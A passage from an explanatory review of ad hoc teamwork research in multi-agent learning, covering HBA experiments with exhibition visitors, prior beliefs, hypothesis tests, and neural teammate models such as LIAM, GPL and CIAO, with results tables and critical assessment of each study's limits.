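| JAL | 82.5% | 90.1% | 82.7% | 72.0% |
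| CJAL | 82.6% | 86.9% | 84.6% | 73.1% |
| WoLF-PHC | 82.1% | 91.0% | 80.1% | 70.2% |
| Regret matching | 81.7% | 91.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% |
| Nash Q-learning | 82.6% | 88.6% | 83.5% | 71.4% |

The algorithms' payoffs hardly differed. CJAL most often reached outcomes good for the whole team, but it reached an equilibrium least often. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy concluded that no algorithm was clearly best and that the choice depends on what the team needs. A fair outcome may suit a group of robots that should all use similar amounts of energy, whereas an equilibrium may suit an agent in a market where many others might cheat.

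One hint in favour of agent modelling came from the 21 games without conflict. JAL and CJAL, which model the other players, averaged 3.99 and 3.98 points out of 4, while WoLF-PHC and regret matching, which don't, averaged 3.94 and 3.91. Nash Q-learning also did very well in these games, because it kept to an equilibrium and its partner adapted. This worked less well in the games with conflict, where Nash Q-learning ended in an equilibrium less often than three of its four rivals, even though it always played its own part of one.

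These figures describe the last fifth of each play, after 80,000 rounds of practice. They don't measure performance in the first few dozen rounds, when an agent that meets a stranger has to do well.

### HBA in level-based foraging

In the foraging experiments, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy gave each agent 1,000 runs of at most 1,000 steps, and every run began with random positions and levels. All the algorithms used the same learning program and the same simulator for planning ahead, so they differed mainly in how they predicted their partners.

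Some partners followed one of four rules. The first sent the partner to the nearest visible item, and the second sent it to the nearest visible item it could load alone. The third sent it to the item nearest the centre of all the players it could see, and the fourth sent it to the item closest to all of those players that they could load together. Other partners were JAL and CJAL agents, which learned during the run.

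In a preliminary test on an 8 × 8 grid with one partner and five items, the partner switched rules every 10 to 20 steps. HBA with a posterior weighted towards recent actions was significantly more efficient than HBA with the ordinary product posterior, and as efficient as a version that was always given the partner's current rule.

The main test used a 10 × 10 grid with two partners and eight items. Each partner could see only part of the grid and had a 20% chance of being "defective", meaning it changed its behaviour at random every 10 to 30 steps. HBA's list contained versions of the four fixed rules with unlimited sight, so it never contained a partner's exact type.

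HBA with the product posterior was still more than twice as efficient as JAL, CJAL and WoLF-PHC, and with the time-weighted posterior it was more than three times as efficient. It completed about 83% of its runs, against 73% to 75% for the other three. Six people who did not know the technical details also each played all 1,000 runs over seven days. They completed every run, and the best of them was more efficient than even an HBA agent that always knew its partners' true types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy put this down partly to people's much greater ability to plan.

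HBA beat the rival algorithms by a large margin, but it started with much more information. Its designers also wrote the partners, and its list had the partners' rules right but was wrong about how well they could see. JAL, CJAL and WoLF-PHC had to learn from nothing in a world with a huge number of states. The result therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that a short and slightly wrong list is far better than no list. It does not show what happens when the list is badly wrong.

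### Conceptual types

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used a conceptual type to handle cases where the list of types was badly wrong. It predicts that a partner will do what it recently did in similar situations, giving more weight to closer matches. If there are no similar situations, it treats all actions as equally likely.

They tried four measures of similarity, each as the only entry on HBA's list. The strictest treated two situations as alike only if the whole grid was identical, which rarely happens twice. The best compared only the partner's square and the items left. With it, HBA achieved good efficiency compared with the version that knew the partner's type. More elaborate measures, which counted nearby positions as partly similar, did worse. With all four, HBA completed about 86% of its runs, the same share as the informed version.

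In the harder test with two partners, adding conceptual types made no significant difference. The JAL and CJAL partners had learned to behave much like the two nearest-item rules, which HBA already had on its list. Conceptual types worked when HBA had nothing else, but the experiment included no capable partner that behaved unlike everything on the list.

### Playing against exhibition visitors

At the Royal Society Summer Science Exhibition in London in 2012, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had 427 visitors play simple games against their programs. Of these, 186 played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and 241 played Rock-Paper-Scissors. The players were aged 9 to 72, with an average age of about 17.

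The staff picked visitors at the stand at random, sat them at a laptop and explained the rules. Each person chose one of the two games and played 20 rounds against HBA and 20 against another program, which was CJAL in the Prisoner's Dilemma and JAL in Rock-Paper-Scissors. The order of the opponents was random, and the visitors didn't know which program they were facing.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy expected people to switch between several simple habits, so they gave HBA short lists. For the Prisoner's Dilemma there were five types:

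- always cooperate
- tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move
- tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row
- an optimist, which starts by cooperating and may go on doing so after a defection if cooperation has worked before
- a pessimist, which starts by defecting but may try cooperation

The Rock-Paper-Scissors list included copying the opponent's last move, repeating a move until it loses, and avoiding one's own recent moves.

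| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Rock-Paper-Scissors |
|---|---|---|
| People | 186 | 241 |
| HBA's rival | CJAL | JAL |
| Average payoff of the two programs | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Main difference | Both sides cooperated in at least 5 of the last 10 rounds in over 28% of games with HBA, and in none with CJAL | HBA won 53.71% of its games, JAL 43.98% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the combined score of program and person was significantly higher with HBA than with CJAL. HBA itself scored about as much as CJAL, so most of the extra points must have gone to the people, although HBA was not programmed to raise their scores.

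HBA cooperated because the types it considers for the other player react to its actions. If a person plays tit for tat and both have cooperated so far, HBA gets 30 points by cooperating in all ten remaining rounds. Defecting in all ten gets it 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. HBA could compare these totals because it looked up to ten rounds ahead. CJAL looked equally far ahead, but it had to estimate the person's reactions from a few observations and needed new evidence whenever those reactions changed.

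Albrecht and Ramamoorthy describe this as HBA's ability to "manipulate the beliefs of humans" so that both sides ended up cooperating. They recorded moves and scores but did not ask anyone what they believed, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The experiment does show that HBA's play led more people into sustained cooperation, although well over half of the games did not end in that much cooperation.

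In Rock-Paper-Scissors, HBA planned only one round ahead, and its advantage came from detecting changes sooner. According to its posterior, the average person went through 8.25 types in 20 rounds and kept each for about 2.5 rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the figures were 4.45 types and about five rounds. These figures are weak evidence that people switch habits so often, because the posterior would also jump between types if a person followed one steady rule that wasn't on HBA's list.

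The visitors were a useful sample for comparing two programs because they varied widely in age and had no training with either program. Each person also played both, so differences between people could not favour one program. But the visitors were mostly young and interested enough in science to visit an exhibition, and they played for points in games of two or three moves, where little depended on the result. The experiment cannot show how adults would treat such a program at work, over weeks, or with money or safety at stake, or whether five types would be enough for a task that takes more than a few minutes to explain.

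### The effect of prior beliefs

HBA gave all types equal prior probability in these experiments. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2019; first appeared in 2015) found that this choice can be harmful, even though a few observations can overturn any reasonable prior. Crandall was at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi, where Albrecht was a visiting student.

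They returned to the 78 two-player games and tested ten ways of setting the prior. HBA received ten types, always including the opponent's true type. The opponent was either a randomly generated type, in games of 100 rounds, or one of two learners that modelled HBA's behaviour, in games of 10,000 rounds. The types came from three families that adapt to the other player: decision trees, small neural networks, and agents that lead, follow or punish.

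HBA often identified the opponent within three to five rounds and usually within 20, but the prior still affected its long-run payoff in every family and against every kind of opponent. Different priors led to different opening moves, the opponent adapted to those moves, and the rest of the game developed differently. HBA could recover from a bad start if it planned far enough ahead. A smaller increase in planning depth sometimes made the effect of the prior larger, because HBA then detected differences between types that it had missed before and acted on them too early.

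A designer can use this effect deliberately. The "utility" prior favours types against which HBA would earn a lot, and it consistently raised HBA's own payoff compared with equal probabilities. The "Stackelberg" prior favours types that would earn a lot themselves, and it raised both the opponent's payoff and the total. The formula raises the expected payoff to the tenth power, so a type with a 10% higher expected payoff starts with about 2.6 times the probability. A prior that favoured a random half of the types had no consistent effect, so strongly favouring some types over others is not enough by itself to help.

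Albrecht and colleagues compare this to optimism. HBA acts as if its opponent is favourable, gains if this is true, and quickly corrects itself if not. In his doctoral thesis, *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (2015), Albrecht likens initial beliefs to "anticipation" or "prejudice". The quick correction depends on the true type being on the list, which the experiment guaranteed. An optimistic prior could be a serious mistake if the list were incomplete, but the study did not test this.

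### Types with unknown numbers in them

Many behaviours depend on continuous parameters. For example, a foraging partner's skill level, viewing radius and viewing angle may all be unknown. To cover every combination of ten values for each, a designer would have to list 1,000 versions of the same type.

*Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), based on work done at the University of Texas at Austin, presented a method that needs less computation. The learner keeps one estimate of the parameters for each type. After each of its partner's actions, it picks one or more types, improves their parameter estimates, and then updates the posterior over types as before.

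The experiments compared three ways of improving an estimate. Gradient ascent moves it towards values that make the latest action more likely. An approximate Bayesian update keeps a probability distribution over possible values. Global optimisation searches for the values that best explain the whole history. The tests used two sizes of foraging grid, with 500 tasks in each, and four types of agent: two leaders that choose their own items and two followers that go where they think others are going.

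The learner completed far fewer tasks when it had the wrong parameters. When it knew the true type's parameters, it completed 98% of the tasks on the smaller grid and 79% on the larger one. With random fixed values, it completed 71% and 41%. In many of the failures, a critical list led it to repeat the same useless actions for ever.

All the methods for estimating parameters did better than random values. Global optimisation completed the most tasks but took about a second per update. The Bayesian method took 0.05 seconds and gave the best balance between speed and success. Updating one type per step worked about as well as updating all four, with roughly a quarter of the computation. The learner did best when it usually updated the type whose estimate was expected to change most and occasionally tried the others.

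Worryingly, the learner was often confident in the wrong type, even though the true type was on its list. On the smaller grid, it gave the true type an average final posterior probability of 0.975 if it knew the parameters, but only 0.40 with the Bayesian method and 0.48 with global optimisation. Yet with every method it ended up more than 90% sure, on average, of some type.

### Testing whether a hypothesis is true

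A learner in that position needs a way to question its favourite type without comparing it with the others. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, which first appeared in 2015, gave it a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the partner behaves exactly as the learner's model predicts. The model can be one type or a mixture of types weighted by the posterior. At each step, the test works like this:

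1. The learner records the partner's action. It also draws an imaginary action from the model's probabilities for the same moment, so that it builds up a real sequence and a simulated one.
2. It scores how well each sequence fits the model.
3. It computes the test statistic, which is the difference between the two scores, averaged over all steps so far.
4. It draws further sequences from the model, usually 50, and computes the same statistic for them. The results show how large a difference to expect by chance if the model is true.
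5. It fits a curve to these results. If the real statistic lies too far out on the curve, it rejects the model.

With $K$ ways of scoring, the statistic after $t$ steps is

$$T=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[z_k(a^{\tau})-z_k(\hat a^{\tau})\Big]$$

where $a^{\tau}$ is the partner's real sequence up to step $\tau$, $\hat a^{\tau}$ is the simulated one, and $z_k$ is the $k$-th score. One of the scores divides the probability that the model gave to each action by the probability of the model's most likely action, and averages the result.

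Suppose the model is the "helper" from the foraging example, which goes to the level-3 item with probability 0.8. Going there scores 1, and staying away scores 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so a true helper averages 0.85. A partner that goes with probability 0.6 averages 0.70, but the posterior wrongly identifies it as a helper. The gap of 0.15 persists while the differences expected by chance keep shrinking, so the test eventually rejects the helper model.

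The statistic follows a normal distribution in the long run, but its distribution can be lopsided early in a game. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore fitted a skew-normal curve, a bell curve that can lean to one side, and refitted it as evidence came in. They also replaced the usual p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme, with a ratio that is easier to compute, the height of the curve at the observed value divided by its height at the peak. They rejected a model when this ratio fell below 0.01. On a normal curve, that happens about three standard deviations from the centre, where the usual p-value is about 0.0024, so the test requires stronger evidence to reject a model than a p-value threshold of 0.01 would.

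The first experiments used 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, with agents that chose among 2, 10 or 20 actions according to random probabilities. Half of the models were correct. With suitable scores, the test made the right decision at close to 100% of the steps, and each step took less than 10 milliseconds. A score that only compared how often each action occurred overall failed to detect wrong models, because over thousands of steps all the random agents used every action about equally often.

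The test was much less reliable against partners that adapt. It still accepted correct models in most cases but often failed to reject wrong ones, because it relies on whatever behaviour the interaction happens to produce. As long as the learner cooperates, for example, a partner that always cooperates behaves exactly like one that plays tit for tat, so no statistic can distinguish them. When Albrecht and Ramamoorthy made the learner act at random, it saw more of its partner's behaviour and accuracy rose, especially for decision trees. Accuracy remained fairly low for neural networks, some of which differed only by tiny probabilities. Acting at random also makes the learner less helpful to its partner.

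### Recognising an agent by how it plays

The Edinburgh group later turned the same test into a way of logging in. *Towards Quantum-Secure Authentication and Key Agreement via Abstract Multi-Agent Interaction* (Ahmed, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme in which a user's program and a server exchange a series of actions, and the server accepts the user only if the actions fit a secret model the two share. With at least 50 exchanges, the server rejected all the attacks the researchers tried, including one that used data from 100 earlier sessions. It also rejected about one genuine user in ten, who could try again. Training the server to choose revealing actions cut the number of exchanges it needed by 70% to 79% compared with random actions, so active probing can achieve much that passive observation could not. The claim that the scheme would withstand quantum computers is a conjecture.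 The paper also describes a version in which more than two agents authenticate one another. By 2022, Ahmed and colleagues report, the group had added tests based on a neural network.

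## Experiments with learned models of teammates

HBA needs a person to list the ways a partner might behave. From 2020, the Edinburgh group replaced this list with neural networks that produce a vector summarising the learner's observations of its partner. The vector takes the place of HBA's type, and nobody has to decide in advance what its numbers mean.

HBA's two-type list in the foraging example could not describe a partner who went to the level-3 item with probability 0.6. A network can learn to predict 0.6 if it has trained with such partners. The designer then has to supply training partners instead of writing types. If the partners are too alike, the network has the same weakness as a list of types that is too short.

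### Modelling others from the learner's own observations

Most earlier neural models of other agents needed to know what those agents saw and did while the learner was at work. A robot with a short-range camera does not have this information. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the learner could manage with only its own observations and actions. Their method, Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), has an encoder and a decoder:

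1. At each step, the encoder takes the learner's latest observation and previous action. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a memory from one step to the next. It produces a vector $z_t$.
2. The decoder takes $z_t$ and tries to reconstruct what the other agents observe at that moment and which actions they choose.
3. The learner's policy chooses an action from its own observation and $z_t$.
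4. After training, the designer discards the decoder, and the learner keeps the encoder and the policy.

The encoder never receives the other agents' data, but the decoder can only succeed if $z_t$ contains information about them. Training therefore pushes the encoder to pick up whatever clues the learner's own observations offer. The two networks minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\lVert\hat{o}_t-o_t\rVert^{2}-\log\hat{p}_t(a_t)\Big]$$

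where $H$ is the length of the episode, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are what the other agents observed and did, $\hat{o}_t$ is the decoder's reconstruction of $o_t$, and $\hat{p}_t(a_t)$ is the probability it gave to $a_t$. If the decoder gave the true action a probability of 0.9, the second term adds about 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds about 2.3.

The policy learns from the reward at the same time, using a standard reinforcement learning method, but the encoder learns only from the reconstruction.

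Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three environments and prepared ten fixed policies for the other agents in each:

- In double speaker-listener, two agents each have to reach the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They exchange messages, and the partner's policy determines which message stands for which colour.
- In level-based foraging, a learner and a partner collect four items on a 20 × 20 grid. The learner sees only four squares in each direction, and the partner sees everything. The partner follows one of four written rules or one of six policies that came from reinforcement learning.
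- In predator-prey, the learner is the prey and three predators hunt it, so the task is competitive.

In one episode of double speaker-listener, the learner was red but could not see its own colour. At first, the model's decoder gave all three colours a value of about 0.3. By step 7 it favoured blue, and the learner set off for the blue landmark. After step 10, when the learner had sent several messages and observed how its partner reacted, the decoder switched to red, and the learner turned towards the red landmark. Over many episodes, the decoder identified both the learner's colour and the partner's action with more than 90% accuracy after ten steps. It predicted actions less accurately in the other two environments, where the other agents were often out of sight.

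The comparison included five other methods, all using the same reinforcement learning algorithm. FIAM, which had full access to the other agents' information, served as an upper reference point, and NAM, which had no separate agent model, as a lower one.

| Method | What it learns from in training | What it knows about the others when running |
|---|---|---|
| LIAM | The others' observations and actions | Only what the learner sees |
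| FIAM | The others' observations and actions | Their observations and actions |
| NAM | The learner's own experience, with a recurrent policy | Only what the learner sees |
| VariBAD | The learner's own next observations and rewards | Only what the learner sees |
| CBAM | A label that identifies the others' policy | Only what the learner sees |
| CARL | Matching the learner's history with the others' history from the same episode | Only what the learner sees |

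Averaged over five training runs, LIAM's returns were closer to FIAM's than to NAM's in all three environments. CBAM, which classifies the partner, came close to LIAM in double speaker-listener, where the ten policies used clearly different messages. It did worse in the other two, where the classifier could not tell the policies apart. When the researchers combined message codes and ways of moving to make 100 policies for double speaker-listener, the gap between LIAM and CBAM widened considerably. A single policy struggles to learn 100 separate responses, whereas LIAM's vectors record what the partner is saying and seeing, which many of the 100 policies have in common.

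All six ablations (versions with one part removed or changed) achieved lower returns than the full method in double speaker-listener. Returns fell significantly if the decoder reconstructed only observations or only actions, or if the encoder lacked either of its two inputs. The worst version reconstructed the learner's own next observation and action instead of the partner's. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from the other agents' data and not just from a larger network with a memory.

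LIAM cannot work if the other agents' behaviour does not affect what the learner observes. In that case, the encoder learns only an average over all the partners encountered in training. Papoudakis and colleagues also tested LIAM only on short lists of numbers, and they expected reconstruction to work poorly on camera images, where most pixels are irrelevant.

A more serious limit for ad hoc teamwork is that the learner was evaluated only with the ten or 100 partners it had trained with. The experiments show that a learner can recognise a familiar partner from a small amount of information within a single episode, but they do not test how it handles an unfamiliar one.

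### Doing without the partner's data

During training, LIAM also needs a record of the other agents' observations and actions. A simulator can provide this easily, but a rival company is unlikely to share its robots' sensor data, and nobody can record exactly what a person notices.

Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025), in *RecBayes*, removed this requirement. They worked in Lisbon, Delft, Rio de Janeiro and Eindhoven, not at Edinburgh. Their agent first practises with each known team on each known task. For every combination it trains a separate policy and records only its own observations and actions. A recurrent classifier then learns from these labelled records to estimate which combination the agent is facing. At work, the agent blends its stored policies:

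$$\pi_t(a)=\sum_{k}p_t(k)\,\pi^{k}(a)$$

where $p_t(k)$ is the classifier's probability for combination $k$ and $\pi^k$ is the policy for it. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that its team is heading left and 40% sure that it is heading right. If each stored policy follows its team, the agent goes left with probability 0.6. HBA would compare expected payoffs and, if a match on either side was worth the same, always go left. The blend takes much less computation, but it makes less use of the same beliefs.

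The tests used foraging and predator-prey tasks on grids of up to 10 × 10, with up to 970,200 states, and the agent saw a 5 × 5 window of the grid. An earlier method that also worked without access to states or teammates' actions used explicit tables and was tested on problems with at most 4,831 states. Ribeiro and colleagues report that the new agent identified the teams and tasks and helped complete the tasks efficiently.

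However, the method needs a label for every training record, and it covers only teams and tasks that the agent has met before. The teams in the tests followed only three strategies. The method may also struggle with larger collections, since CBAM, which also relied on a classifier, had trouble with 100 policies. The comparison is not exact, because CBAM had one policy for all partners, while this method has a separate policy for each combination.

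In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues at King's College London and Oxford changed what the agent tries to find out about its partner. In their example, a person doing chores with a household robot leaves a bulky object for the robot to carry. The person may prefer to do something else or may be unable to lift it. Knowing which can help the robot plan both this chore and later ones.

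The robot models its partner as a list of capabilities, each either present or absent. With ten capabilities there are 1,024 possible lists, and the partner's list stays the same across tasks. An action that needs a missing capability has no effect. After each task, the robot samples possible lists, plans how the team would have done the task under each one, and compares these plans with what happened. It then uses the lists that fit best to plan the next task.

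Unlike LIAM and the classifier, this approach needs no training partners. But it assumes that both agents know the shared goal, and that the robot sees the full state and has a good enough model of each task to plan with. In simulated housework, the robot worked out what its partner could do within a few tasks and gave the partner fewer impossible jobs.

People were harder to assess because they often departed from the single plan that the program had computed, so a capable person with an unusual approach could look incapable. Fifteen participants produced 225 recorded games of Overcooked, in which two players cook and serve meals together. When Tisnikar and colleagues compared the players' actions with several plans, the estimates improved substantially. The study used only recordings, so it does not show whether people would get on better with a robot that used these estimates.

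### Open teams and graph-based policy learning

LIAM's decoder has a fixed number of outputs, which suits a team of fixed size, but in traffic or at the scene of an accident, agents come and go. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues formalised this problem, called open ad hoc teamwork, and proposed a method for it in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2021). Höpner was at the University of Amsterdam and the others were at Edinburgh.

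Rahman and colleagues' open stochastic Bayesian game extends the stochastic Bayesian game to teams of changing size. Only some of the agents that could ever appear are present at each step. A joint action specifies which agents are present and what each one does. Given the state and the joint action, the transition function sets the probabilities of the next state, which agents will be present, and what types they will have. As in the original game, the learner does not see the types. The game includes only the learner's reward, so teammates may have other aims. The definition allows an agent's type to change at any time, but Rahman and colleagues kept it fixed from the agent's arrival to its departure.

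The Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL) method has three parts. The first is a recurrent network that infers each agent's type. It keeps one vector for each agent present and updates it at every step. A new agent starts with a vector of zeros, and the program deletes an agent's vector when that agent leaves.

The second part estimates the joint value, the return the learner can expect if everyone present takes particular actions. An ordinary learner estimates only the value of its own actions. If a teammate earns a reward while the learner stands idle, it gives the credit to standing idle. GPL avoids this by splitting the joint value into terms for individuals and terms for pairs:

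$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{j}Q_j(a_j)+\sum_{j<k}Q_{jk}(a_j,a_k)$$

Here $Q_j(a_j)$ is what agent $j$'s action contributes to the learner's return, and $Q_{jk}(a_j,a_k)$ is what agents $j$ and $k$ contribute by acting together. All the terms also depend on the state and the type vectors. One small network computes all the individual terms and another computes all the pairwise ones, so adding an agent doesn't require another network.

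The third part is a graph neural network that predicts teammates' actions. It treats the agents as points in a graph and passes information along the links between them, so the same program works for a team of any size. For each teammate $j$, it estimates the probability $q_j(a_j)$ of every action $a_j$.

The learner cannot simply pick the joint action with the highest value, because its teammates may not play their part in it. GPL instead weights each term by the probability of the actions in it. The value of the learner's own action $a_i$ is

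$$\bar{Q}(a_i)=Q_i(a_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_{a_j}q_j(a_j)\big[Q_j(a_j)+Q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\big]+\sum_{\substack{j<k\\ j,k\neq i}}\sum_{a_j,a_k}q_j(a_j)\,q_k(a_k)\,Q_{jk}(a_j,a_k)$$

In the earlier foraging example, the learner's individual term for the safe item is 2, its pairwise term for meeting its partner at the level-3 item is 3, and the other terms are 0. If the network predicts a 0.74 probability that the partner will come, the level-3 item is worth 0.74 × 3, or 2.22. This is more than the safe item's 2, so the learner goes to the level-3 item. HBA calculated the same figure from its posterior over two written types.

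The split saves much computation in larger teams. Without it, the learner would have to evaluate every combination of its teammates' actions. Five teammates with six actions each have 6⁵, or 7,776, joint actions, but they form only ten pairs with 36 combinations each, or 360 pairwise terms.

| Teammates with six actions each | Joint actions | Pairwise terms between teammates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 36 |
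| 5 | 7,776 | 360 |
| 9 | 10,077,696 | 1,296 |

With five teammates, the individual terms and the pairs that include the learner add only 61 terms for each action the learner considers. The 360 terms are the same whatever the learner does, so they don't affect its choice at that moment. Training still needs them because they are part of the return the network has to predict.

The saving depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the joint value is a sum of individual and pairwise terms. This can fail. For example, three level-1 agents beside a level-3 item can load it only if all three try. If each pair that tries contributes 1, the sum is correctly 3 when all three try, but it is 1 when only two try, and the true value is then 0. No choice of individual and pairwise terms gives the right value in every case. Rahman and colleagues acknowledged that the split could lower returns in tasks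 with certain reward functions.

The other assumption is that teammates choose their actions independently, given the situation. If two teammates always go to opposite sides and each is equally likely to go left, GPL gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, although two of them never occur.

### Results in teams larger than those in training

Rahman and colleagues tested GPL in three games in which the learner could see the whole state. In foraging, agents collected items on an 8 × 8 grid. In Wolfpack, hunters chased prey on a 10 × 10 grid, and capturing it took at least two hunters. Each hunter in the capturing pack received a reward of twice the pack's size, while a hunter that approached the prey alone lost 0.5. In FortAttack, the learner was one of several guards defending a fort against attackers, and both sides could shoot.

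*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which agents came and went. In Wolfpack, a teammate stayed for 25 to 35 steps, left, and could return after another 15 to 25 steps, possibly with a different type. In FortAttack, agents dropped out when an opponent shot them. Teams had up to three agents in training and up to five in testing.

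The main comparisons were with learners that lacked some of GPL's parts. Each used an ordinary network or a graph network, with or without the action predictor. Those with the predictor received its output as an extra input instead of using it in GPL's formula. The researchers also used two existing methods, MADDPG and DGN, to train whole teams jointly, and then placed one member among the unfamiliar teammates. The table gives the average returns in the larger teams over eight training runs.

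| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL with soft policy iteration | 2.40 | 37.61 | 16.82 |
| GPL with Q-learning | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
| Graph network and action predictor | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| Graph network | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Ordinary network and action predictor | 1.22 | 14.24 | −3.51 |
| Ordinary network | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |
| One member of a MADDPG team | 0.91 | 19.20 | −4.83 |
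| One member of a DGN team | 0.64 | 2.18 | −5.98 |

The two GPL versions differ only in how they learn and use action values. One always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and the other, the soft version, chooses higher-valued actions more often. Both scored higher than the other methods in every game. The lead was largest in FortAttack, where the better GPL version scored about twice as much as its nearest rival. In foraging the lead was small, and only the soft version was significantly better than the partial learners.

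Agents from jointly trained teams did badly in most cases with teammates they had not trained with, even though they had done better with their training partners. This is the gap between self-play and cross-play in an open team.

In 2023, Rahman and colleagues concluded from the training results that an action predictor does not improve returns unless the learner combines it with joint values. In larger teams, however, adding the predictor as a simple extra input more than tripled the graph network's return in Wolfpack but lowered it in foraging. Using a graph network did not always help either, as it scored less than half as much as the ordinary network in Wolfpack. Only the combination of the action predictor, joint values and graph network worked well in all three games.

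To explain the lead in FortAttack, the researchers examined the learned pairwise terms. The value of a guard shooting at an attacker within range rose during training and had a correlation of 0.85 with the learner's return. Because one network computes the terms for every pair, the learner could discover that shooting was useful by watching other guards do it. A learner without joint values had to hit an attacker itself to discover this, and trained attackers usually shot a beginner before it could.

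A correlation between two quantities that both rise during training is weak evidence by itself. But the partial learners did not assign higher values to states where a guard had an attacker within range, which makes the explanation more convincing.

Every teammate in these experiments had a fixed policy. It could react to what the others did on the grid, but it did not learn from them. The same is true of the partners in the LIAM experiments. In this respect the newer tests are narrower than Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's foraging experiments, where some partners were programs that learned during the run. A person who works with a robot for an hour changes how they behave towards it, and the robot's type vector then describes their earlier behaviour. Rahman and colleagues noted that teammates who change during an episode might need more complex models.

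### Open teams with a limited view

A learner that sees only part of an open team has to work out who is present as well as how they behave. The 2023 article extended both the game and the method to this case. In the extended game, the learner's observation depends on the state and on which agents are present. A teammate's type includes what it can see, because robots from different factories may carry different sensors.

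Rahman and colleagues compared three ways of representing what the learner cannot see, and connected each of them to GPL:

- An autoencoder works much like LIAM. It turns the learner's history into one vector for each possible teammate, and a decoder learns to reconstruct from it who is present, the state and the teammates' actions.
- A particle filter keeps a collection of complete guesses. Each guess says which agents exist, what state and type they have and what they just did, and it has a weight that depends on how well it fits the latest observation.
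- A variational autoencoder produces a probability distribution over vectors, and the learner averages its action values over samples from this distribution.

The autoencoder earned significantly higher returns than the other two models and standard single-agent methods. It also coped better with new team sizes and with teammates that had not appeared in training. The particle filter was the best at tracking whether an unobserved teammate was still present, but it represented the state and the teammates' actions less accurately and earned lower returns. Maintaining several explicit possibilities seems more principled than using a single learned vector, as the autoencoder does, but the number of guesses a particle filter needs grows quickly with the number of unknowns, which is one likely reason it did worse.

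Like LIAM, all three versions need the full state and the teammates' actions during training. Ribeiro and colleagues say the method also relies on teammates' actions to identify a team while working with it, but according to Rahman and colleagues, the learner has only its own observations and past actions after training.

### A theoretical basis for the split

GPL's split into individual and pairwise terms was a practical choice. In *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) objected that the split "lacks convincing explanations", which they considered an obstacle to using GPL where people have to trust it. They worked at the University of Manchester, the University of Freiburg and Aalto University.

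Their answer comes from a branch of game theory that studies which groups agents would form and stay in. In a coalitional affinity game, every pair of agents has a weight, and an agent values a group by adding up its weights with the other members. Suppose the weights are 2 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and −2 between A and C, and that being alone is worth 0. In a group of all three, A gets 0, B gets 3 and C gets −1, so the group is unstable because C would rather be alone. If A and B form a pair without C, any other group that would make one of its members better off would make another worse off. This arrangement also has the highest total value. If no weight is negative, no agent gains by leaving the group that contains everyone.

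Wang and colleagues added states, types and changing membership to this game. The learner must act so that the current team is stable, which they equated with maximising the sum of all members' values over time. The long-run value then splits into individual and pairwise terms, as in GPL, but no pairwise term can be negative.

They built this condition into a new version of GPL called CIAO. One variant links every agent to every other, as GPL does. The other links the learner to each teammate but does not link teammates to each other, on the grounds that teammates who have never met and do not adapt have no relationship to represent. After training in teams of up to three, the fully linked variant earned more than GPL in most of the tests with up to five and up to nine agents. The variant with fewer links seemed better in smaller teams and with teammate types new to the learner. Forcing the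 pairwise terms to be negative made both variants much worse.

The theory gives conditions under which GPL's split is correct but does not show that real tasks meet them, and the item that takes three level-1 agents to load still does not fit. The idea of a stable team is also only an interpretation of these experiments, because teammates joined and left at random times whether or not the team suited them. The proof that learning converges excludes every step on which an agent joins, even though agents both join and leave open teams. Wang and colleagues ignored this restriction in practice because such steps were rare, and they found that doing so made little difference.

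The CIAO experiments covered foraging and Wolfpack but not FortAttack. In FortAttack, GPL had learned useful negative terms for guards who strayed into an attacker's range, so it is unclear whether the new condition would help or hurt in a game with opponents.

### Several controlled agents among strangers

Ad hoc teamwork usually concerns one learner, but a company that sends robots to a shared warehouse will probably send several. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) defined a version of the problem with several learners in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*. Most of them were at the University of Texas at Austin, including Stone and Arrasy Rahman, who had developed GPL at Edinburgh. In each episode, a random number of agents under the designer's control join a random selection of unfamiliar agents, and all the agents receive the same reward. The problem becomes ordinary ad hoc teamwork when there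 is only one controlled agent, and joint training when there are no unfamiliar agents.

A small game shows why training one good ad hoc agent and copying it isn't enough. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one agent chooses 1. Unfamiliar teammates choose 1 with probability 1/3.

- With one controlled agent and two strangers, the team wins with probability 4/9 whatever the controlled agent does.
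- With two controlled copies of the same policy and one stranger, the best the team can do is again 4/9, when both copies choose 1 with probability 1/3.
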